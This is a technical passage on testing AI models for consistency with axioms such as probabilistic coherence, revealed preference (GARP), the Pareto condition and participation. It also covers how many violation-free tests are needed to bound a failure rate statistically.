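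Correcting a set of inconsistent forecasts is guaranteed to improve their total logarithmic accuracy score, by an amount equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build ArbitrageForecaster, which asks GPT-4o mini several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that the bettor would choose, and returns the one for the original question. Corrections based on the negation and paraphrase rules made forecasts more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. One likely reason is that the guarantee applies to the total score for the set, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the answers.

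*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correction reduces the total error but can make one forecast worse. A forecaster gives a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least five. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both, which has a lower total squared error whatever the election result. But if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the correction makes it wrong.

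Yuan and colleagues applied several corrections to a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. Before correction, its forecasts for an event and its negation had an average squared gap of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An LLM without special training also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The researchers also trained a model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions before revising each probability. This model produced the most accurate forecasts, improving the Brier score by 9.3%, but it left some inconsistency, reducing the three measures of it by 82% to 90%. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%.

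Training a model to forecast can make its violations of some rules less serious and its violations of others more serious. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used Paleka and colleagues' checks to compare an 8-billion-parameter model before and after such training. The guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the And check, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

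### All the bets at once

Each of the ten checks covers only a few related questions. Under de Finetti's theorem, introduced earlier, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit, so a full test has to consider every combination. Andrews and Sarkar do this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), the program finds

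max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where ω runs over the possible outcomes and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the combined range. At these odds, a bettor who stakes one third of a unit on each of the two ranges and one third against the combined range profits by about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

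This profit is also the smallest error that could explain the inconsistency. The three probabilities can be made coherent if each may change by up to 0.011, but not if the limit is lower. Unlike the distance from the axiom, which measures how many answers have to change, this profit measures how far they have to move.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return for 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events these ranges can form that are neither impossible nor certain. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by profit and by accuracy gave largely the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The test also detects the forecaster that always answers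 0.5, because its probabilities for the four ranges add up to 2. Betting against all four guarantees a profit of 0.25, more than the average for any of the 15 models.

Small changes to the prompt affected the size of the violations. The researchers added irrelevant notes to prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Most of the notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way," increased its incoherence. A note expressing optimism and one in which the user guessed a probability of 70% caused the largest increases, up to about tenfold. Random variation explains little of the model's incoherence on the original prompts, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five runs.

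When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. This may help explain the better results in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared the probabilities that models gave to the possible outcomes of a single event. Most models scored very well on two simple rules, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. A model with a low incoherence score may therefore be less coherent when users ask related questions in separate conversations.

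### Contradictory choices from budgets

We can also use prices to measure how serious a contradiction between choices is. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on meat and tomatoes each week for two weeks.

| Week | Meat, per kg | Tomatoes, per kg | Bundle chosen | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 kg meat, 2 kg tomatoes | $9.50 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 3 kg meat, 3.5 kg tomatoes | $8.00 |

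In week 1, the model could have bought the week 2 bundle and had 50 cents left. If more food is always better, its choice shows that it prefers the week 1 bundle. But in week 2, it could have bought the week 1 bundle and had $2 left, so that choice shows the opposite preference.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. If a chain of choices shows that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, then the model must not choose y when x costs less than the budget. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives each bundle a number, and the model behaves as if it chose the affordable bundle with the highest number. Many functions may fit the same choices, so satisfying GARP does not identify the model's goals.

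Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a set of choices breaks the axiom. The tester multiplies every budget by a factor e before checking which other bundles the model could have afforded. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the week 2 bundle cost 95% of the week 1 budget. If e is just below 0.95, that bundle no longer counts as affordable, and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.95, which economists often interpret to mean that the model wasted up to 5% of its budget.

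A money-pump index instead measures the total profit a trader could extract from the model, as a share of spending. The trader buys the week 2 bundle for $9.50 at week 1 prices and sells it to the model for $10 in week 2. The trader also buys the week 1 bundle for $8 at week 2 prices and sells it for $10 at week 1 prices. The total profit is $2.50 on spending of $20, or 12.5%. Afriat's index gives a milder result because it depends only on removing the weaker of the two conflicting preferences.

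Andrews points out a weakness in each index, and both appear if the model instead buys 3⅓ kg of each food in week 2, which costs exactly $10 at either week's prices. The choices still break GARP, because the model could have bought the week 1 bundle for $8 in week 2. But any reduction in the week 1 budget, however small, removes the contradiction, so Afriat's index is a perfect 1. The money-pump index is 10%, but it drops to zero if the model buys slightly more meat and slightly fewer tomatoes in week 2, because that bundle is too expensive for week 1 and GARP then holds. Andrews proves that if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget, then with probability 1, Afriat's index equals 1 only when GARP holds.

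### Comparing a model with a random chooser

A set of choices may satisfy GARP only because the test was too easy to pass. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking how often a chooser who picks a random point on each budget line would break the axiom. That frequency is the test's power against random choice.

With the two budgets above, the test has very little power. The model breaks the axiom only if it chooses more than 3⅓ kg of meat in week 1 and more than 3⅓ kg of tomatoes in week 2. A random chooser does each with probability 1/3, so it breaks the axiom only one time in nine.

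In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a much more powerful test, in which 99.9% of simulated random choosers broke GARP. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice: risky assets, payments now or later, payments to oneself or another person, and food. GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the kind of choice. Its average efficiency index was at least 0.997 for each kind, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks.

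The result depended heavily on how the prompt expressed prices and offered the choice. When the researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", without changing the available bundles, GPT-3.5's average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they offered 11 bundles from each budget line instead of a free choice, it fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. These figures are mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but a tester of any model has to vary the wording in the same way.

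A model can also beat a random chooser by following a simple habit. If it always spends half its points on each good, it satisfies GARP at any prices. It also passes another of Chen and colleagues' tests, because it buys less of a good when the price rises. Their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 instead shifted spending towards the cheaper good. Andrews stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent and still have terrible beliefs and goals. It can also pass separate tests of its probabilities and its preferences without using those probabilities when it chooses, so Andrews recommends a further test on investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events.

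Index values from different tests are hard to compare. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use a data set in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP. The average efficiency index for all 154 was 0.870, well below the figures for people in Chen and colleagues' study. However, the 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, while the people in Chen and colleagues' study each made 25 choices between two. Adding choices to a data set can lower the index but never raise it, so a longer test tends to make the same person look less rational.

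*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used random choice as the pass mark. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models chose from 100 randomly drawn combinations of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Even a consistent model could break GARP, because the list might not contain the combination it would prefer. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency index with those of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. A model passed if it scored higher than 95% of the random choosers, which does not mean that it obeyed GARP. Seven models passed, but about two of 39 random choosers would too, so some of the seven may have passed by chance.

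Few models choose completely at random, so a test's power against a random chooser may be a poor guide to its power against more realistic faults. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, instead consider any chooser whose purchases change smoothly with prices and income. A tester who draws budgets at random can calculate how many choices are enough to detect a departure of a given size from rational choice with a given power. The calculation requires a known limit on how quickly purchases can change, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to determine. An LLM whose choices jump at round-number prices would also violate the assumption that purchases change smoothly.

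### When a severity score misleads

Buchanan and Foster scored the portfolio choices of twelve models on six axioms, but their scores do not all measure severity in the same way. All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000 on monotonicity, but the test is pass-or-fail, and a model can pass it while often picking the worse portfolio.

The score for independence of irrelevant alternatives depends on the size of the violation. This axiom requires the odds of choosing portfolio a over portfolio b to stay the same when the tester adds a third portfolio that is worse than both. If the odds change by a factor of r, where r is at least 1, the score is 2/(1 + r). Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 to a factor of about 1.17.

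A large change in the odds may hardly affect what the model chooses. If the odds of choosing *a* over *b* rise from 1,000:1 to 15,000:1, the score is 0.125, but the probability of choosing *a* only rises from 99.90% to 99.99%. A change from 2:1 to 1:2 reverses the model's preference, yet it gets a much better score of 0.4.

The score also favours models with weak preferences, because a model that is indifferent between all portfolios has even odds between any two, and adding another doesn't change them. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model's token scores responded to differences in portfolio value. Gemma 4's responded almost 40 times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B's. The seven open-weight models rank in almost the same order from weakest to strongest response as from best to worst independence score, with one neighbouring pair swapped. The five proprietary models do not follow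 this pattern. For the open-weight models, a low score may partly reflect strong preferences, so a tester should also report how often the added portfolio reverses the model's choice between the original two.

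## Testing the Pareto condition

The Pareto condition is harder to test than monotonicity or coherence because the tester has to find an answer that the model did not give and that dominates the one it did. One answer dominates another if it suits everyone at least as well and at least one person better. Finding a dominating answer proves a violation, but one may still exist even if the tester checks a thousand alternatives without finding it.

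A tester can therefore confirm a failure but rarely a pass, even for a single request. The share of requests for which the tester finds a dominating answer is a lower bound on the violation rate, and it depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. If a model violates the condition on 30% of requests and the tester finds a dominating answer for half of those, the measured rate is 15%.

The tester also has to decide which answers are available. In Bachmann and colleagues' proposed model, an alternative counts only if the system could have produced it for that request. An LLM that samples its answers gives almost any text a tiny probability, so the tester needs a threshold, such as appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

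### Two tests and what they miss

Bachmann and colleagues suggest two ways to find a rival answer. The sampling test draws rivals from the system's possible answers and counts how often one dominates the actual answer. The no-input test runs the system again without anyone's stated preferences. If the new answer dominates the original, including those preferences made the result worse.

For example, a pupil who likes video games might ask the chatbot that recommends degree courses what to study. An education authority wants the reply to cover public and private institutions, a parents' association wants it to include information on scholarships, and a university wants it to mention its courses. Each of the three rates four possible replies from 0 to 10.

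| Reply | Authority | Parents | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chatbot's actual reply, three public degrees | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B: the reply without stated preferences | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C: reply A with scholarships added | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| D: public and private degrees with scholarships, but not this university's | 7 | 8 | 2 |

Reply A violates the Pareto condition because C is better for the parents and no worse for the others. The no-input test does not detect this violation because it compares A only with B, which is better for the authority but worse for the other two.

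The sampling test can find C only if the sampler produces replies like it. If 2% of sampled replies dominate A, 50 samples have a 64% chance of including at least one. If the chatbot never mentions scholarships unless someone asks, sampling its ordinary replies will never reveal the problem. Bachmann and colleagues suggest letting stakeholders propose alternatives, and here the parents' association would probably propose C.

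Sampling becomes less effective as the number of stakeholders grows. Suppose each sampled reply has an even chance of suiting each stakeholder at least as well as the actual reply, independently of the other stakeholders. Then one reply in eight suits everyone at least as well when there are three stakeholders, but only one in 1,024 does when there are ten. Each comparison also needs a verdict for every stakeholder, which gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

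The no-input test needs no search, but a system that ignores stated preferences can pass it easily. If its answers are fixed, the two replies are identical and neither dominates. If they vary, one reply will sometimes dominate the other by chance, so the tester has to repeat the comparison and check whether the no-input reply dominates more often than it is dominated.

### Participation, anonymity and unanimity

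Unanimity is a weaker version of the Pareto condition. It forbids an answer only if everyone strictly prefers the same available alternative. Reply C does not show that A breaks unanimity, because the authority and the university are indifferent between A and C. The majority criterion is stricter than unanimity and forbids an answer if most people strictly prefer the same available alternative. Reply A breaks it because the authority and the parents both prefer D. However, majority preferences can form a cycle. If the replies in the cycle are the only ones available, every one of them breaks the majority criterion, so a violation is not necessarily the system's fault.

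Participation requires that stating a preference never leaves a person with a worse outcome than staying silent. In symbols, for every person i,

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ⪰ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ),

where the right-hand side leaves out Pᵢ. Some voting rules break this axiom, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox. An AI system might break it if it uses what people reveal for another purpose. For example, a chatbot with instructions to avoid advertising might drop a university from its reply because the university asked for a mention.

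Participation is easier to test than the Pareto condition because the system itself produces both answers. With three stakeholders, each request takes four runs, one with everyone's preferences and three that each leave out one person's. Bachmann and colleagues propose reporting the share of cases that satisfy the axiom, but warn that it would depend heavily on the test data.

Anonymity requires the system to treat all stakeholders equally. A tester can check this by swapping who states which preference and seeing whether the answer changes. A system that ignores everyone satisfies this axiom trivially. It also satisfies participation, because nobody's input changes the answer, and if its answers are fixed it passes the no-input test too. Of the tests described here, only the sampling test could show that such a system's answers are bad for everyone. Anonymity is also a disputable norm, since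 people who are more affected by a decision may deserve more influence over it.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Someone has to judge which of two replies better satisfies a request such as "include scholarships". Developers face a similar problem when they train LLMs by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that scores each answer, and train the LLM to produce answers that score highly. A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot because the tester supplies both answers, so no search is necessary. If everyone prefers A to B and the model scores B at least as high as A, the model violates the Pareto condition.

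Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the standard way of fitting a linear reward model can produce such violations. A linear model describes each answer by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results. The standard fit chooses the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))),

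where r is the score and the sum runs over all the comparisons. Each term is small when the answer that a person preferred scores much higher than the other one.

The proof uses three answers, a, b and c, on which two groups of people disagree completely. It adds a near-copy of each, including a c′ that both groups slightly prefer to c. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a version in which 60% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 1, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. Fitting a linear model to everyone's true rankings gives weights of about 0.26 and 0.02.

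| Answer | Features | Score, 60% group | Score, 40% group | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, yet the fitted model scores c higher. A linear model with either group's weights ranks the pair correctly, so the error comes from the fitting. Because c and c′ are so similar, ranking them incorrectly adds almost nothing to the total. Ranking them correctly would require the second weight to be more than half the first, which would fit the disputed comparisons among a, b and c less well.

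Ge and colleagues proved the result for a broad class of formulas, including the standard one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the proof contains an incorrect value, but that the result still holds once it is corrected. The result depends on the restriction to linear scores. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), if a model can give each answer any score, the standard fit ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer earns one Borda point each time a person ranks it above another answer, so an answer that everyone prefers to B must earn more points than B. But a model with a separate score for every answer has no way to score new ones.

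Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that relies only on which answer of each pair has majority support can also reverse a unanimous preference. They therefore designed a rule that enforces the Pareto condition directly. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the answer that wins the most majority contests, provided that some set of weights can produce the ranking so far and respect every unanimous preference.

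In Rawat's simulation, the standard fit violated the Pareto condition more often as the amount of data grew, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it reversed the unanimous preference in all 30 runs. The rule from Ge and colleagues had no violations at any sample size tested, from 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair.

That perfect record is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect unanimity in real data. The simulated people made random errors, and with such a small difference between c′ and c, each would have chosen c′ only about 62% of the time. Five noisy comparisons could not reliably reveal a unanimous preference, so the simulation presumably gave the rule that information. The practical harm was also small, because both methods ranked answer a first. An LLM that always gave the highest-scoring answer would have behaved the same under either.

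### Remedies for reward models

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the result to models trained on written principles. If each principle acts as a voter, a violation means that one answer can be more helpful and less toxic than another yet receive a lower reward. The Pareto condition matters more here than with a crowd of human raters, because a few principles all favor the same answer more often than many people do.

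They attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a comparison, a large gap between the two scores is penalized whichever answer scores higher, so disagreements keep the weights small. The limited weights then go to fitting comparisons that are common or that involve large differences between answers. Even with a single voter, a fixed limit on the weights can make the model reverse one of that voter's preferences.

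A more flexible model can still violate the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, although their construction needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also constructed violations for neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their weights, and they conjecture that the same holds for the transformer networks on which LLMs are built. These proofs show only that violations are possible and don't establish how often they occur.

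Changing the comparison data can restore the Pareto condition for linear models. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two answers' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, including preferences between answers that are not in the data. If the lengths vary, the model can violate the condition even when the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require them to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. The proof assumes an idealised, continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many real comparisons would be enough.

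Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction, called slack, to each answer's linear score. They find the smallest total slack that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference, which is always possible. But answers outside the training data have no slack, so their scores are purely linear and can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their second method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part.

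The researchers tested both methods on votes in which five people each ranked four LLM-written statements about a topic. Each trial used 500 votes, and they scored the statements without slack.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 2.24% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% |
| Slack with a penalty for linear mistakes | 0.44% |

The standard fit respected almost 98% of unanimous preferences, so violations were much rarer than in the simulation designed to produce them. The researchers measured violations on the same votes they used for fitting, so the figures do not show how the methods would treat new statements. Unanimity among five people is also weak evidence of wider agreement. If 90% of the public prefers one statement, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it 59% of the time.

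### Language models dividing goods

When the set of possible answers is small, a tester can check every one. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) uses problems of this kind. In one, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each good can go to either person or to nobody, so there are 27 possible divisions.

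Giving the third good to the first person and the first good to the second leaves each with 35. This equal division violates the Pareto condition, because giving the first good to the first person and the second good to the second leaves them with 45 and 40. Of the 27 possible divisions, 6 dominate the equal one. Only 5 satisfy the condition, and 2 of those give everything to one person.

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that people had answered in an earlier experiment, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In one problem, only one division left everyone equally well off, and it violated the Pareto condition. People chose it 32.6% of the time, more often than any other division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did.

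Another allocation problem complicates one possible explanation of these results, that the models put efficiency before equality. Three people could each receive a good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and giving the second person 5 units of money would bring everyone to 45. This division is perfectly equal and Pareto efficient. People proposed it 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never. The models' explanations suggest a simpler cause. They often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and sometimes compared the numbers incorrectly. A model that follows this procedure can satisfy the Pareto condition without looking for better alternatives.

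The models' behaviour also changed when they chose from a list. When offered four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Gemini picked equal divisions in less than 2% of its answers overall, and Llama in less than 1%. Using a list can change the test result even for the same choice, because a division that violates the Pareto condition among all possible divisions may satisfy it among those listed.

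All four models date from 2024, so these percentages do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

### Efficiency and inequality

The Pareto condition is weak on its own, since it allows one person to receive all three goods. Kim and colleagues list random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking, among the rules that satisfy it. Standard RLHF with unrestricted scores also satisfies it. But if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, RLHF of this kind trains the model to give the majority's answer every time.

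Kim and colleagues therefore add a proportionality requirement. If a share w of people rank an answer first, the system should give that answer with probability at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the system in this example would give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. A tester can estimate these probabilities by sampling, without searching for a better alternative. A weakness of this requirement is that it ignores how people rank the answers below their first choice.

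The condition can also be too strict, as when people choose an equal division although another would give everyone more. This objection is weaker if people value equality itself, because their choice may then satisfy the condition. Hosseini and Khanna calculated each person's benefit only from the goods and money that person received. Suppose the second person in the three-goods example would rather have 35 when the other also has 35 than have 40 when the other has 45. Then the division worth 45 and 40 no longer dominates the equal one. All four models, like many people, also sometimes left a good unassigned to prevent envy. This violates the Pareto condition if people care only about their own share, but it may not if they also care about what others get. Before counting such answers as violations, a tester has to ask people to compare whole outcomes, including what everyone else receives.

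## What a test with no violations shows

A tester who looks for a dominating answer and finds none has learned little about whether the model satisfies the Pareto condition. Each test case for monotonicity, transitivity or coherence, however, ends in a pass or a violation, so a long run of passes limits how high the violation rate can be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model passes n independent test cases from the same input distribution. If its violation rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

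(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

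| Passes, with no violations | Upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 3,000 tests could still break the axiom 1,000 times in a million uses, even if real use resembles the test inputs. Bounding the violation rate at one in a million takes about three million passes.

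The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular model's violation rate is below the bound. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. The widely used safety benchmark AdvBench has 520 tests, and Kaur calculates that the same model would pass that many 59.4% of the time.

The bound also depends on how many cases could have revealed a violation. In the earlier loan example, the model refused 3% of applicants, so only 30 of 1,000 cases tested the rule. A run with no violations bounds the violation rate at 0.3% of all applicants, but at 9.5% of refused applicants. The bound is also weaker if the oracle misses violations. If it catches 75% of them, 3,000 passes bound the true rate at 0.13% instead of 0.1%.

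### When the test finds some violations

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to x violations in n cases. Each of its limits solves the equation

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. For the upper limit, the sum runs over k from 0 to x, which makes it the probability of seeing x violations or fewer. For the lower limit, k runs from x to n.

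*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how LLMs adapt to a user's state, reports such intervals. Human raters found 3 safety failures in 90 cases with Claude, a rate of 3.3% with a 95% interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. For all the models together, they found 13 failures in 360 cases, and with four times as many cases the interval was about half as wide, from 1.94% to 6.10%.

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so when x is zero, its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of the one-sided 3/n. After 3,000 passes, the two-sided limit is about 0.12%. Testers should therefore report whether they used a one-sided or two-sided interval.

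*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the more common normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred cases. For an observed violation rate r in n cases, this approximation gives the interval r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With no violations, the margin is zero, which would mean the tester is certain that the model never fails. With 3 violations in 90 cases, the interval runs from −0.4% to 7.0%, which includes impossible negative rates and ends well below the exact upper limit.

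In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, where the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, 95% intervals from 100 cases contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is much worse when violations are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases finds no violations 37% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero.

They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better in small samples, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. But a claim of safety may justify the extra width. With no violations, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, or 0.09% after 3,000 passes. A model with a true violation rate of 0.095%, which is above that bound, would still pass all 3,000 tests 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than the 5% the method is supposed to allow.

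An interval can also show that a test was too small to decide. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines decision rules that should break a promise at most 5% of the time. It counts the promise as kept if the whole interval lies at or below 5%, broken if the whole interval lies above 5%, and undetermined otherwise. It tests each case with 2,000 draws and retests undetermined cases with 10,000. The retest is a second chance to wrongly declare a promise kept, so the risk of that error can rise from 2.5% to as much as 5%.

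### Ten variants of one scenario

The rule of three treats every test as independent. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and then vary the wording or names in each, and a model that fails one variant is likelier to fail the others. If each scenario has m variants whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the violation count is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this by adding up the covariances between pairs of results. In terms of variance, n tests are therefore worth

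n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 tests are worth 3,000/5.5, or about 545. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

Kaur warns against using this number to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, because it matches only the variance and is not a real count of independent tests. Kaur instead recommends models such as the beta-binomial, in which each scenario has its own violation rate. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial gives a bound of 0.34%. But if most scenarios never cause violations and the rest cause them in half of their variants, the correlation is still about 0.5 and the bound is 0.5%.

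The tester cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a run with no violations, because 3,000 passes look the same whether variants fail independently or always fail together. The tester has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from a similar model that sometimes failed, or use a bound that does not need it. If the 300 scenarios are independent and none produced a violation, at most about 1% of scenarios would produce one in at least one of their ten variants. The violation rate for single tests is therefore also at most about 1%.

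### Many prompts once, or a few prompts often

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. If a rule takes one call to check, a tester could use 3,000 calls in several ways, and finding no violations would support a different claim in each case.

| Design | What a clean run bounds |
|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, once each | The average rate over the input distribution, at 0.1% |
| 30 prompts, 100 times each | The average rate on those 30 prompts, at 0.1%; the share of all prompts that always cause a violation, at 9.5% |
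| 1 prompt, 3,000 times | The rate on that prompt, at 0.1%; nothing about other prompts |

Sending many prompts once each is the best way to estimate the average violation rate, but it cannot show how violations are distributed across prompts. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt causes a violation once in 1,000 answers, or that one prompt in 1,000 always does. The second case is much worse for a user who keeps sending that prompt.

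Repeating the same prompts soon adds little information about how a model answers other prompts. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), LLMs classified each item ten times, and the correlation between repeats (ρ) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models. Ten answers to an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the lowest correlation, 20 answers would be equivalent to only 1.89, and no number of repeats could exceed 1/ρ, or 1.99. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people LLMs mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

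Kaur shows how a report can mix up counts of prompts and counts of answers. For its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such an answer. The rate per answer matters more directly to users, but a reader cannot calculate it because the card does not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

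### Several axioms, and stopping early

Testing more axioms makes it more likely that at least one will show no violations by luck. Suppose a model breaks each of 20 axioms at a rate of 0.1%, and the tester runs 3,000 separate tests of each. Each axiom has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. The correction that Rauba and colleagues suggest for false alarms, dividing the 5% allowed for error by the number of axioms, also works here. Each bound then uses 0.25%, whose natural logarithm is about −6, so the bound rises from 3/n to about 6/n, or 0.2% after 3,000 passes. All 20 bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, even if the results for different axioms are related.

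If every test case checks all 20 axioms, the tester can avoid the correction by deciding in advance to count a case as a failure when the model violates any of them. A run with no failures then bounds all 20 violation rates at 3/n, because no axiom's violation rate can exceed the overall failure rate. But a violation of one axiom raises the bound for all of them.

Stopping when the results look good also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a tester wants to show that the violation rate is below 0.1% and plans to stop after 3,000 cases if there are no violations. If there is one, the tester extends the test to about 4,750 cases and accepts one violation in total. If there is a second, the tester extends it to about 6,300 cases and accepts two. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass each of these tests alone only 5% of the time. If the tester tried them in turn, the model would pass 9.4%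 of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

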